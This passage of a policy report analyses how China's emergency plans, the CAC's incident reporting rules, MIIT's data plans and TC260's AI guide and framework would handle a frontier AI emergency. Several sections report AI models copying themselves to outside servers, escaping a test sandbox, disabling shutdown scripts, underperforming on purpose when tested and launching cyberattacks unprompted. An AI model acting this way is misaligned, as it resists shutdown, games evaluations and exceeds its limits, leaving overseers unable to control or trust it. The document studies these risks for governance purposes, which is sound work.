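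On 28 February 2025, three days after Xinhua published the plan, Xi Jinping also grouped AI with more familiar dangers at a Politburo study session on the "Peaceful China Initiative", the Party's programme for public order and security. He said that public safety work should shift towards prevention, according to the translation in CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Unwavering Implementation of the Holistic Approach to National Security*. He called for strengthening disaster prevention and relief, work safety, food and drug safety, cybersecurity and AI security.

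Xi therefore treated AI security as separate from cybersecurity, but the plan does not classify them separately. The other areas on his list have fairly obvious lead agencies. MEM deals with disasters and work safety, the market regulator with food and drugs, and the CAC with cybersecurity. AI security has no obvious lead agency, and the published account of the session did not name one. AI was also a small part of the speech, which put protecting the political system first. Concordia AI saw the session and the plan as following from a July 2024 Central Committee resolution that linked AI safety with national security, and it expected more concrete measures.

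The plan does not explain how to monitor AI, either. Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities at set intervals and to commit in advance to safeguards for models that cross a threshold. Officials could then monitor the test results. The paper calls China's preparations for an AI emergency underdeveloped.

### How reports go up

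Under the plan, the organisation where an emergency happens must respond first. It must act at once to contain the harm, report truthfully to the local Party committee, government or relevant department, and ask for any help it needs. Anyone else who learns of an emergency should call 110, the police number, or report it some other way. Local authorities may not stop others from sending urgent reports to higher authorities.

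Officials must immediately report any event that could develop into a major or especially major emergency, even if it does not yet meet the criteria for those levels. This would be useful with AI, because a model that has just copied itself to an outside server may have done no damage, and a strict damage threshold would not require anyone to report it. But the rule depends on someone recognising how serious the event could become, and a county official may not be able to tell.

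The published text does not define "immediately" in hours. The 2005 plan gave local authorities and departments at most four hours to report major and especially major emergencies, and separate rules from 2025 set deadlines for cybersecurity incidents. The new plan's only published deadline in hours is for the first press conference, which officials should normally hold within 24 hours. Zhang and colleagues note that California gives large AI developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

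### Who takes command

If an emergency looks major or especially major, the two most severe categories, the plan in principle gives command first to the Party committee and government of the province where it happens. Cities command the response to relatively major emergencies and counties to general ones. At each of these levels of government, the Party secretary and the head of government jointly lead the command body, whereas the law guarantees a place on it only for the head of government.

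It may be hard to say where an AI emergency is happening. The company could be in Hangzhou, its servers in Guizhou and the failing power grid in Hebei. For emergencies that cross provincial borders, the plan allows either a joint response or command by a higher authority, but the published text does not explain how to choose between them. The plan also relies heavily on an on-site headquarters with authority over every rescue team and all equipment at the scene. This works for a fire at a data centre, but it would not give a province similar control over copies of a model running elsewhere.

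The Central Committee and the State Council make the main decisions on especially major emergencies. They can use an existing national command body or approve a new one "according to actual needs", but no level of damage obliges them to. They choose the officials who run the body, and its members come from Party, government and military departments and from the affected areas. It can send a working group or set up a forward headquarters.

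The law gives the State Council the power to create such a body, but the plan brings the Party leadership directly into the decision. A senior Party figure such as Cai Qi, who oversees the CAC, could therefore run the response instead of the premier or a vice-premier. The plan also makes the choice of commander a political decision during the emergency. The top leaders could decide quickly if they agree that the event is serious, but if they are still unsure what has happened, the province could remain in charge for some time.

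The lead department depends on the type of emergency. Each department coordinates emergencies in its own field and does the general coordination for the relevant national command body. For network, data and information security incidents, that department is the CAC, listed under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. This is the closest the plan comes to naming a lead agency for an AI emergency, but the CAC would coordinate the response while the province, or leaders appointed by Beijing, commanded it.

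A national command body could settle disputes that the CAC could not. It can move resources between regions, decide on requests from local authorities, and manage relations between those authorities and centrally run organisations in their areas. Important requests go to the Central Committee and the State Council. Experts may advise the body and, if necessary, join the response, so it could bring in AI researchers from outside the lead department.

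The plan's specific measures are mostly for physical disasters. They include search and rescue, medical treatment, evacuation and closing off areas. In remote places, officials are supposed to spread warnings by banging gongs, blowing whistles and knocking on doors. MIIT must keep emergency communications working, and the NDRC, the National Energy Administration and the State Grid company must keep the electricity on. In an AI emergency, the commanders might need the same organisations to disconnect a network or cut the power to a data centre. The plan allows measures proportionate to the harm, which could include a shutdown, but it does not specify who would order one.

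### When emergencies combine

A serious AI emergency could quickly cause others. If AI agents shut down part of the power grid, patients might die in hospitals, a chemical plant might lose its cooling, and people might panic and withdraw their savings. The CAC, the National Health Commission, MEM and the police would each have a role under the plan.

The plan notes that different types of emergency often overlap, happen together or set off others. It calls for analysing each case and coordinating the response, but has no rule for choosing the lead department, such as picking the one that deals with the original cause or the one that deals with the most casualties. Either rule could work badly in an AI emergency, since the cause may be unknown at first and the greatest harm may shift from one field to another. Leaving the decision open makes sense, but it means a combined emergency probably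 needs a national command body sooner than a simple one.

The plan also makes early escalation easier. For extreme events that are unlikely, dangerous and outside normal experience, officials must "decisively" raise the level of the response. They may also activate a response when they judge that an emergency is about to happen. An escaped model would seem to fit both provisions. Even with these provisions, a local official who raises the alarm over an AI system may have to justify shutting down an important business before there is any visible damage.

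### Whether the Ministry of Emergency Management could lead

MEM has a reasonable case for leading because it already coordinates much of the emergency system. The plan requires it to make sure that emergency plans at different levels fit together, and any department that drafts a specialised national plan must consult it before seeking approval. The State Council's General Office guided the system of plans until 2018, when the leadership created MEM and gave it that work, according to the ministry's explanation of the rules on emergency plans, *文字解读《突发事件应急预案管理办法》* (2024). MEM would therefore probably have a say in any future plan for AI, even if the CAC or MIIT wrote it.

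MEM also keeps staff on duty around the clock at its national command headquarters and runs the national fire and rescue force, which the 2025 plan describes as the backbone of emergency rescue. The State Council's five-year plan for the emergency system, *“十四五”国家应急体系规划* (2021), credited the reforms that created the ministry with a more unified approach to all kinds of disaster. It said that agencies had begun to assess risks together and that rescue teams moved into position before disasters struck. The CAC has no comparable record of moving large numbers of people and supplies. If an AI-driven attack cut off a city's water, much of the work would be delivering water and helping people in hospitals and care homes, which MEM would be better at organising than the CAC.

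The main argument against MEM leading the response comes from the plan, which makes MEM responsible for coordinating the response to natural disasters and work accidents but assigns network incidents to the CAC. MEM also makes sure that other departments' plans fit together, but this does not give it command over those departments in an emergency. It lacks clear authority over networks and models, and its power to close unsafe workplaces would do little about a model running in dozens of data centres.

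MEM's recent priorities suggest that it does not see AI emergencies as its job. Huang (2026), in *应急管理部:2026年将重点聚焦自然灾害防治等*, reported that the ministry would focus that year on natural disasters, work safety, disaster warnings, local emergency management and fire safety. The details included glacial lakes, forest fires and strengthening hospital wards against earthquakes, but did not mention AI or computer networks.

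The case against MEM as overall lead is stronger. MEM would most likely run rescue and relief while another department deals with the AI system. It could still lead at first if nobody knew that AI was involved. For example, an explosion at a chemical plant would look like an ordinary industrial accident until investigators examined the control software. MEM might then have to hand over some or all of the response in the middle of the emergency.

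### The missing plan for AI

As of early December 2026, China does not appear to have published a specialised national plan for AI emergencies. An unpublished plan or internal departmental procedures may exist, but public documents from 2026 mostly describe an AI emergency system as not yet built.

In March 2026, China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 called for managing AI risks throughout a system's life, including safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reported that the draft said a system for doing this "should" be developed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that the wording closely follows Xi's speech of April 2025. The only specific risks the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, none of which is an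 emergency on the scale of an AI system shutting down a power grid.

Miao Wei, a former minister of industry and information technology, made a more practical proposal at about the same time. In an article in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, he called for several departments to set up a joint mechanism for managing AI security emergencies and to hold regular drills, Concordia AI reported. This suggests he did not think an adequate mechanism already existed. The general plan requires national command bodies and the departments that lead the drafting of emergency plans to organise regular exercises, but without a specialised plan for AI, no department is clearly required to rehearse an AI emergency.

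Later documents do not appear to have filled the gap. In June 2026 the State Council issued a plan to modernise the emergency system by 2030, including stronger command mechanisms. Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) describes tasks for workplace safety and natural disasters but does not mention AI. The July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a review of AI law by the law firm Merits & Tree, listed no emergency plan among the month's main developments, but reported that the NDRC was speeding up work on an AI law. Both sources are summaries, so they are only weak evidence that no plan exists.

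A specialised plan could settle much of what the general plan leaves open by defining an AI emergency, setting the conditions for each level of response and naming a department to coordinate the others. Officials would then not have to fit the event into another category first. For now, the closest substitute is the national plan for cybersecurity incidents, which would help only if officials classified the AI emergency as a cybersecurity incident.

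## The cybersecurity incident plan and the 2025 reporting rules

China's rules for cyberattacks are more detailed than its general emergency plan, and they would apply to any frontier AI emergency that damaged a computer network. A 2017 national plan sets out who coordinates the response. The CAC's reporting rules, in force since November 2025, set deadlines of between half an hour and four hours for reporting a serious incident. MIIT has its own plan for incidents involving industrial and telecoms data. These documents give the CAC a good claim to be the default lead agency for an AI-driven cyberattack, but a weaker one when a dangerous model has not yet damaged anything.

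### The 2017 plan

The CAC, under its Party name, issued the National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Plan in January 2017 and published it that June, according to Ning, Wu and colleagues at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. The WannaCry ransomware had hit more than 150 countries in May. In China, it stopped online payments at petrol stations and encrypted papers at colleges, according to a Xinhua report in Beijing Review (2017). China does not appear to have published a revised plan since.

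Under the plan, the CAC coordinates the response, while MIIT, the police and the secrecy authorities deal with incidents in their own fields. The CAC has an emergency office, which Ning and colleagues say coordinates across departments and regions, does the command body's routine work and directs the technical support teams.

Local versions show the division of labour in more detail. In Cangxi, a county in Sichuan, the *苍溪县网络安全事件应急预案（试行）* has the police monitor threats to critical information infrastructure and investigate crimes. The economic and information bureau, the local counterpart of MIIT, monitors telecoms and industrial networks. The secrecy bureau handles incidents that involve state secrets, and the county Party's national security office deals with infiltration and spying. The county's Party cyberspace office coordinates them. Shanghai Municipality's (2019) plan gives the city's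 Party cyberspace office the same role.

An especially major incident calls for a temporary headquarters. OpenGov Asia defines this as an incident that paralyses many important systems, or one in which the loss or falsification of state secrets and sensitive information gravely threatens national security. In Cangxi, the county leader responsible for cyberspace affairs is the commander, and the members come from the agencies that share the work. If a national headquarters followed the same pattern, Cai Qi would be the obvious commander and the CAC would run his supporting office, though the top leaders could choose someone else.

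The plan also has four levels of warning, with red as the highest. Under Cangxi's version, only the national emergency office can issue a red warning, and the colours apply to possible incidents as well as actual ones. The CAC could therefore issue a red warning about an AI agent before it had done any damage. Cangxi's cyberspace staff would then have to keep someone on duty around the clock, and its technical teams would go on standby. The national plan requires departments to open international communication channels when a threat from abroad appears suddenly, according to a Reuters report published by Gadgets 360 (2017). This could give the CAC a part in the planned US-China channel for AI incidents.

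Officials also practise for cyberattacks. Cangxi requires at least one exercise a year, and under the national plan, the authorities must organise rehearsals. Local officials are therefore probably better prepared for a cyberattack than for any other kind of AI emergency.

The local plans exclude what they call information content security incidents, which they leave to a separate plan. Cangxi's exclusion is almost identical to the one in the Chongqing Local Financial Supervision and Administration Bureau's plan, which suggests that both copied it from the national text. Cangxi defines these incidents as spreading banned information, inciting rallies or stirring up sensitive issues online in ways that endanger national security, social stability or the public interest. The drafters evidently had political unrest in mind, but the exclusion could also cover some AI incidents. If a chatbot gave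 its users instructions for making a pathogen, officials might treat the answers as banned content and turn to the separate plan, which no agency appears to have published. As the main content regulator, the CAC would probably still be in charge, but the 2017 plan's headquarters and emergency office might not be involved.

### Who must report, and to whom

The 2017 plan is of little use until the CAC learns of an incident. The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures, which the CAC issued in September 2025, apply to every "network operator" in China. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the law firm Zhong Lun, explains that the term covers the owners and managers of networks and anyone who provides services through them. A company that offers an AI model online is therefore a network operator and must report any incident that is relatively major or worse.

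The deadlines depend on the kind of operator. The CAC set them out in its official answers to reporters, *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问*:

| Operator | Who hears first | Deadline | Next step if the incident is major or especially major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | The sector's regulator and the police | 1 hour | The regulator tells the CAC and the MPS within half an hour |
| Central Party and state bodies and their affiliates | The body's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | That office tells the CAC within 1 hour |
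| All other operators | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | That office tells the CAC within 1 hour, and other provincial departments at the same time |

News of a major incident should therefore reach the CAC in Beijing within an hour and a half if it affects critical infrastructure, and within five hours if it affects an ordinary company. Sector regulators and the police hear about attacks on the most important systems before the CAC does, probably because they already supervise the operators and can send people to the site.

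The rules for ordinary companies also skip several levels of government. Under Cangxi's plan, a township or county department has two hours to report a less serious incident to the county cyberspace office, which has another hour to tell the city. A private company under the 2025 measures reports directly to the province. This should help in an AI incident, because a county official is unlikely to know how to assess a report about a misbehaving model.

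Operators must also follow any separate reporting rules for their industry and promptly tell the police if they suspect a crime. Incidents that involve state secrets come under the secrecy authorities' rules, according to China Law Library's translation of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. Operators' contracts must require their security and maintenance suppliers to tell them about incidents. If a supplier noticed that an AI agent it ran on a bank's network was behaving strangely, the contract would require the supplier to tell the bank, which would then have to decide whether to tell the government.

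Operators can report by telephone, website, WeChat, email or fax. The website and email address belong to CNCERT, so its engineers may be the first people at the CAC to see many reports. The first report must describe the affected system, the time and place, the type and level of incident, the harm so far and any steps taken. Operators that don't yet know the cause may report it later.

The official form has no field for whether AI was involved. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, reproduces the WeChat version. The form's boxes include malicious programs, cyberattacks, data security, equipment failures, hidden security risks and "other". The operator can describe the cause and any clues about the attacker in its own words, but those fields are optional. CNCERT could therefore receive ten reports about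 the same AI agent, all marked as cyberattacks, and not learn for some time that they were connected.

Operators have some reason to report honestly. According to JETRO, the amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for a company and 1 million yuan for the people responsible if failing to meet security duties leads to serious harm, such as a large data leak. Late or false reports that lead to serious harm bring heavier penalties. Operators that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time may get a lighter penalty or none.

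### What counts as especially major

The CAC attached a guide to the measures that grades incidents largely by numerical thresholds. A company has to report once critical information infrastructure has been completely down for 30 minutes or has lost its main functions for two hours. It also has to report a leak of more than 1 million people's personal data or direct losses of more than 5 million yuan. Zhong Lun also lists the disruption of essential services, such as water, electricity or medical care, for more than 100,000 people or 30 per cent of the population of a prefecture, the level of government between county and province.

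The thresholds for an especially major incident are much higher. MIIT grades data incidents separately, and its figures do not always match:

| Harm | Especially major under the CAC's measures | Especially major under MIIT's data plan |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of service | Critical infrastructure down completely for 6 hours, or without its main functions for 24 | Important telecoms networks or systems down or seriously abnormal for 24 hours |
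| Leak of personal data | 100 million people | 100 million people, or 10 million if the data is sensitive |
| Direct economic loss | 100 million yuan (about $15 million) | 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) |
| Theft of or tampering with important data | Especially serious threat to national security and social stability | Especially serious threat to national security, social order, the economy or the public |

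Any one of these is enough. Even MIIT's financial threshold is well below the billions of dollars in damage that Zhang and colleagues use to define an AI catastrophe. A national-scale AI-driven attack would therefore almost certainly reach the top grade, but so would many incidents far less serious than a frontier AI emergency. The grade would alert senior officials, but they couldn't tell from it whether they were dealing with an expensive outage or the start of a far worse emergency.

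The CAC's thresholds also reflect its interest in content. If hackers post illegal material on a provincial government's website or a very large online platform, and the material gets more than a million views or 100,000 shares on social media, the CAC grades the incident as especially major. A six-hour failure of critical infrastructure gets the same grade.

### MIIT's plan for data incidents

MIIT issued its plan, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, on 31 October 2024, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *PRC Issues Emergency Response Plan for Data Security Incidents for Trial Implementation*, and the plan took effect the next day. It covers the theft, leaking, destruction, alteration or misuse of data in industry, telecoms and radio, but excludes military data and state secrets.

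MIIT's internal leading group for cybersecurity is at the top of the ministry's structure and has overall command of especially major incidents. Below it, the ministry's Cybersecurity Administration Bureau runs a coordinating arrangement called the "data security mechanism", which commands the response to major incidents. Provincial regulators handle relatively major incidents, and companies deal with general ones themselves.

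A company that finds a relatively major or worse incident must immediately tell its provincial regulator, which for a telecoms carrier is the communications administration. If the regulator thinks the incident is major or especially major, it has 10 minutes to telephone the mechanism and 30 minutes to send a written report. The mechanism then has 20 minutes to telephone the leading group and 40 minutes to report in writing. These deadlines are much shorter than the CAC's, but they apply only within MIIT's hierarchy.

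MIIT must report major incidents to the office of the national data security coordination mechanism, not to the CAC, and the ministry's leading group works under the same mechanism. The Data Security Law of 2021 in effect made the Central National Security Commission responsible for setting up the mechanism. A large theft of telecoms data could therefore bring in the national security leadership even if nobody had declared a national security crisis. MIIT's plan does not identify the agency that houses the mechanism's office, so the CAC or one of the security services could be closely involved.

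MIIT has another plan, from November 2017, for attacks and failures on the public internet. It applies to carriers, domain name services and internet companies, according to USITO's *MIIT Issues Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan for Public Internet*. The plan's emergency office works under the leadership of both the CAC and MIIT, according to CMS's *MIIT publishes the emergency response plan for cybersecurity incidents*. MIIT's line of authority therefore leads towards the CAC when a carrier's network goes down, but towards the national data security mechanism when someone steals the carrier's data, and an AI agent could easily do both within hours.

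### A worked example

Suppose at 09:00 engineers at a large state-owned carrier discover an intruder in the network. It is an AI agent, although they don't know this yet. It has copied the personal data of 20 million customers and is deleting records that the network needs to connect calls. Every phone on the carrier's network in one province has lost service. Assume the provincial network is critical information infrastructure, since the State Council's regulations list public communications among the important sectors. The data leak already makes the incident major under both the CAC's measures and MIIT's plan.

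The times below assume that the carrier calls its provincial regulator after 10 minutes, that each office in MIIT's chain starts counting when it hears the news, and that everyone uses all the time available:

| Time | Who reports to whom | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | The carrier tells the provincial communications administration | MIIT's data plan |
| 09:20 | The administration telephones MIIT's data security mechanism, and writes by 09:40 | MIIT's data plan |
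| 09:40 | The mechanism telephones MIIT's leading group, and writes by 10:00 | MIIT's data plan |
| 10:00 | The carrier reports to MIIT, as the sector's regulator, and to the police | CAC's measures |
| 10:30 | MIIT reports to the CAC and the MPS | CAC's measures |
| No fixed hour | The carrier reports a suspected crime to the police | CAC's measures |
| No fixed hour | MIIT reports to the office of the national data security mechanism | MIIT's data plan |
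| No fixed hour | The carrier's parent company sends MIIT its own account | MIIT's data plan |

MIIT's leaders could know about the attack 50 minutes before the ministry has to tell the CAC, though in a case this serious they would probably call sooner. If the carrier's first call to the provincial administration counts as its report to the sector's regulator, which is unclear, MIIT would have to tell the CAC by 09:40.

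The agencies would also receive different accounts. On MIIT's form, the carrier would report the type, importance and volume of the stolen data, in gigabytes or records. The police would want evidence for a criminal case. They would hear from the carrier, and their ministry in Beijing would also hear from MIIT. The CAC would hear from MIIT, because operators of critical infrastructure do not have to report directly to a cyberspace office. None of these reports would necessarily identify the intruder as an AI agent, because the engineers might have seen only a stolen password and a rapid series of commands.

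If the infected system were less important, such as an app for the carrier's loyalty scheme, the carrier would instead have until 13:00 to tell the provincial cyberspace office. If the incident were major, that office would have until 14:00 to tell the CAC. The CAC would then get the report through its own hierarchy, but up to three and a half hours later than for a more important system.

At 15:00 the outage reaches six hours and the incident becomes especially major under the CAC's measures. MIIT's plan would still grade it as major, because the network has been down for less than 24 hours and the carrier's losses are only, say, 150 million yuan. The CAC would then have grounds to seek a national headquarters while MIIT's mechanism was commanding a second-level response. The published rules do not appear to settle which grade should prevail. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of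 China* (CSET translation, 2026) makes the CAC the overall coordinator but leaves the telecoms regulator and the police to act within their own duties, so a national headquarters would probably be needed to settle the matter.

The reports continue after service returns. The carrier has 30 days to send a full analysis through the channels it used under the CAC's measures. Under MIIT's plan, it has five working days to report to the provincial administration, which has 10 working days from the end of the response to report to the ministry.

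### Whether the CAC is the default lead

The best evidence that the CAC would lead is that every major cybersecurity incident should be reported to it, whichever operator is affected. MIIT is told first about incidents in its own industries, and the police about those involving critical infrastructure or suspected crimes. If AI agents attacked a bank, a hospital and a small software company on the same morning, the CAC would most likely be the agency that received all three reports and noticed a pattern. It also runs the emergency office under the 2017 plan and coordinates the response to network incidents under the general plan.

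Officials facing an AI-driven cyberattack would most likely start with the CAC, because no published rule names a different lead. But receiving the reports does not put the CAC in command. In the worked example, it would depend on MIIT for information and on the police for the investigation, and a senior leader would probably command any national headquarters.

This conclusion is harder to extend to a model that is dangerous but has not yet caused damage. The CAC's measures define an incident as an event that "causes harm" to networks, systems, data or the applications that run on them, and has a bad effect on the country, society or the economy. The causes can include human actions and software defects, so a malfunctioning AI model could cause an incident as easily as a hacker could. But the definition covers only events that have these effects, and the thresholds narrow it further.

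For example, a developer might find that an unreleased model had copied itself to a rented server. If no service had failed, no customer data had leaked and the only cost was a few thousand yuan for the server, the company would probably have no duty to report under the measures. The same would be true if a Chinese laboratory's model got around a testing sandbox, as Kimi K3 did in Britain. A regulator could argue that the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, were important data and that their escape was a serious leak. But the company would have to reach that conclusion itself within four hours, when it had good reason to hope the problem was minor.

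Some other rules apply before any harm occurs. MIIT's data plan requires companies to warn their provincial regulator immediately if they think a relatively major data incident may happen. MIIT's 2017 rules on threats to the public internet cover malicious programs and security hazards that have harmed the public or could do so. An escaped model might count as a malicious program, though the examples in the rules are things like viruses and trojans. These early warnings go to MIIT, so if a company lost control of a model, MIIT might have a formal reason to act before the CAC did.

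The Emergency Response Law imposes a general duty to report signs of an emergency but does not explain what those signs would be for an AI model. A 2025 guide for generative AI services deals with AI incidents more directly. Without a clear reporting trigger in the binding rules, the first warning about a dangerous model could depend on whether a developer is willing to invite an inspection before anything has visibly gone wrong.

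## The 2025 emergency guide for generative AI services

In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued a guide to emergencies at generative AI services. It gives companies fairly detailed steps for handling an incident themselves. Published accounts of the guide do not name an agency for companies to call, or one that would take over if they lost control of the situation. TC260's broader AI Safety Governance Framework covers dangers that the guide omits, including loss of control, but mostly discusses how to prevent them.

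The guide is advisory and belongs to a series of "practice guides". In the preface to a January 2026 draft from the same series, TC260's secretariat describes these as technical documents that publicise standards and offer practical guidance. They are not national standards, and a company does not break the law just by ignoring one, though it might still break the binding rules that the guide supports. TC260 wrote this guide to help companies carry out the Interim Measures of 2023, which the CAC issued with the agreement of six other bodies, including the police, MIIT and the NDRC.

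Although the guide is voluntary, companies also have a practical reason to follow their emergency plans. In December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau reported on a year of inspections of registered AI models and services. It warned that if a company cannot prove it followed its own internal rules, officials may treat those rules as evidence of bad management. A company that copied the guide into its handbook but never held a drill could therefore be faulted for bad management after an incident.

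### What a provider should do

TC260 took the guide's incident categories from an existing standard for cybersecurity incidents. There are ten, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), but Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China describes only three. LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) lists the same three "among others", so they are probably the main ones:

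- **Content incidents**, in which a model produces harmful or illegal information. This includes explaining how to hack a system or steal data.
- **Data incidents**, such as leaks, tampering and "poisoning", in which someone plants bad material in the data a model learns from.
- **Cyberattacks**, such as altering a model or flooding a service with so much traffic that it stops working.

In most of the guide's examples of data incidents and cyberattacks, the AI system is the victim. Zhang and colleagues note that the guide also covers cyberattacks generated by AI, but Concordia AI found only brief references to them. The guide is broader than the 2017 cybersecurity plan in one respect, since it covers content incidents, which local versions of that plan exclude.

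A provider grades an incident on the usual four-level scale, from Level 1 (especially major) to Level 4 (general), based on the importance of the affected services and data, the business loss, and the harm to society. Concordia AI gives examples of the top two levels: large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security for Level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data for Level 2.

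Suppose a company runs a medical chatbot that starts showing patients' records to strangers. Under the guide, the company should already have an incident response team and a plan for each type and level of incident, and should have run drills. Its software should monitor the model's inputs, outputs and parameters, as well as the system's traffic, and raise an alert automatically. The team would then classify the incident by type and level, probably Level 2 if many patients were affected. It would activate the matching plan, investigate, and contain the leak, if necessary by suspending the chatbot or retraining the model. It would test the service before reopening it. Afterwards the company should audit its response, update the plan and use the lessons in training.

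This is sensible, and a company that had practised it would act faster in most emergencies. But the company makes all of these decisions, including whether to shut the service down.

### Whom the provider must tell

The guide calls for immediate reporting of incidents at Level 3 or above and routine reporting of Level 4 incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of technology rules. Concordia AI adds that companies must notify regulators of significant incidents. Neither account names a regulator or gives a deadline in hours.

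A company would have to check the binding rules to find out where to report. Under the CAC's 2025 reporting measures, it would usually report to the provincial cyberspace office. The measures are fairly consistent with the guide, since their reporting duty also starts at the third-highest level. But the CAC relies largely on numerical thresholds, while the guide uses a more general measure of social harm. A company might therefore follow the guide's advice and immediately report an incident it judged to be Level 3, even though the law did not clearly require a report.

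It is less clear what happens if the company cannot handle an incident itself. According to Digital Policy Alert, the guide also applies to departments responsible for responding to security incidents, so TC260 evidently expected officials to use it. Neither Digital Policy Alert nor Concordia AI says whether or when those departments would take over, or which of them would be in charge. Under the general emergency plan, the company could ask the local authorities for help, but they are unlikely to have anyone who could stop a model that its own developers could not.

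### What the guide leaves out

Concordia AI found nothing in the guide on loss of control, or on dangerous misuse other than cyberattacks, but it expects the procedures to build skills that companies and officials could later apply to more severe risks. This is plausible for an AI-driven cyberattack, where good logs and a trained team would help whoever took charge, but less so for the other two kinds of frontier AI emergency.

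An incident in which a chatbot helped someone make a pathogen would be hard to grade under the guide. The company might find one worrying conversation in its records, but no data would have leaked, the service would be working normally, and the business loss would be zero. Any harm to society would appear weeks later, in hospitals unconnected to the company. The team could still treat the conversation as a serious content incident if it recognised the danger, but the incident would score low on two of the three measures.

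In a loss-of-control emergency, suspending a service would not stop copies of the model on other people's servers. It also would not stop copies of open models, which anyone can download and run. TC260 acknowledges part of this problem in the third edition of its governance framework, writing that users can remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that its developer cannot update or repair every copy.

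The guide also covers services, so like the Interim Measures it may not apply to a model that its developer is still testing.

### The governance framework

TC260 knew about these risks when it wrote the guide. It adopted the guide on 15 September 2025, the same day it released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The framework is also non-binding, but its scope is much wider. It describes AI risks and suggests technical and regulatory measures against them. TC260 has updated it every September since the first version in 2024.

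Version 1.0 mentioned loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. Version 2.0 added preventing loss of control to its governing principles and introduced a way to grade risks. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control, which he called a "major leap". Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They describe the document as the view of technical experts and policy advisers, so it is better evidence of what China's specialists worry about than of what its ministries are ready to do.

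TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. It prepared the text under the CAC's guidance, with help from bodies that included the CAC's data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version is more specific about how a model might escape control. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

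The guide also describes AI agents that start a cyberattack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. In a severe case, according to the guide, this could cause widespread network incidents without warning. That would be a serious problem for an emergency system that depends on early warning.

In Version 3.0, TC260 treats emergency response as something still to build. The fifth principle calls for work towards a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. Xi Jinping had asked for a similar system nearly a year and a half earlier, in April 2025. Another principle calls for "timely" measures against risks to the public, national security and human survival. TC260 also wants researchers to develop shared rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

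The principles are vaguer about government than about companies. They distinguish the responsibilities of model developers, service providers and users. They list government as one of several sources of oversight, alongside industry self-discipline and public scrutiny, but do not divide the work between the CAC, the police and MIIT. A separate chapter covers governance measures, including top-level policy design and regulatory "sandboxes", where companies can test new products under supervision. As a standards committee, TC260 can recommend what ministries do in an emergency, but it cannot put one ministry in charge of another.

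Version 3.0 of the framework grades a risk by where people use an AI system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is, so a very capable model could get a high grade before anything went wrong. The guide instead grades an incident by its effects. Neither set of criteria makes a high-risk model's first signs of trouble a reason to call the government.

### Setting thresholds in advance

Zhang and colleagues propose connecting the two through "frontier safety policies", in which developers commit in advance to specific precautions if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. For example, a developer might promise that if tests showed a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, it would delay the release and improve its security against theft. The developer would have a response ready before a crisis, and would not need to agree with the government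 beforehand on how likely one was.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework of this kind in July 2025. Crossing one of its "yellow lines" calls for more precautions and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on a model's development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread.

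However, few Chinese developers have adopted voluntary policies. The Chinese companies MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote. Western companies have not been entirely reliable either. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to make the policies compulsory.

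The proposal would build on China's existing registration system, which already requires companies to document their training data and test their models for 31 risks, mostly related to content, discrimination, fair dealing, personal rights and reliability. Companies would also have to test for catastrophic risks and file a safety policy with several thresholds above their current model's abilities. The government could set these thresholds or let each company choose its own. In a February 2024 draft of its testing standard, TC260 had already told companies to pay attention to models that might copy themselves, write malicious software or help make biological and chemical weapons.

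The registration system has the advantage of already existing, but it is busy. The CAC had 1,245 generative AI services on file by the end of October 2026, including 133 added in the previous two months, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Limiting the new tests to the few developers with the most capable models, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, would make sense because officials would otherwise spend much of their time reading safety policies for customer service chatbots.

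Police inspections in 2026 suggest that a filed safety policy could also become a formality unless somebody checks that the company is following it. The Ministry of Public Security's bureau found that most operators still focused on stopping models from saying the wrong thing and lacked verifiable controls over outputs and data. It reminded them that registration, likewise, is a condition of entry and does not prove that a service is safe.

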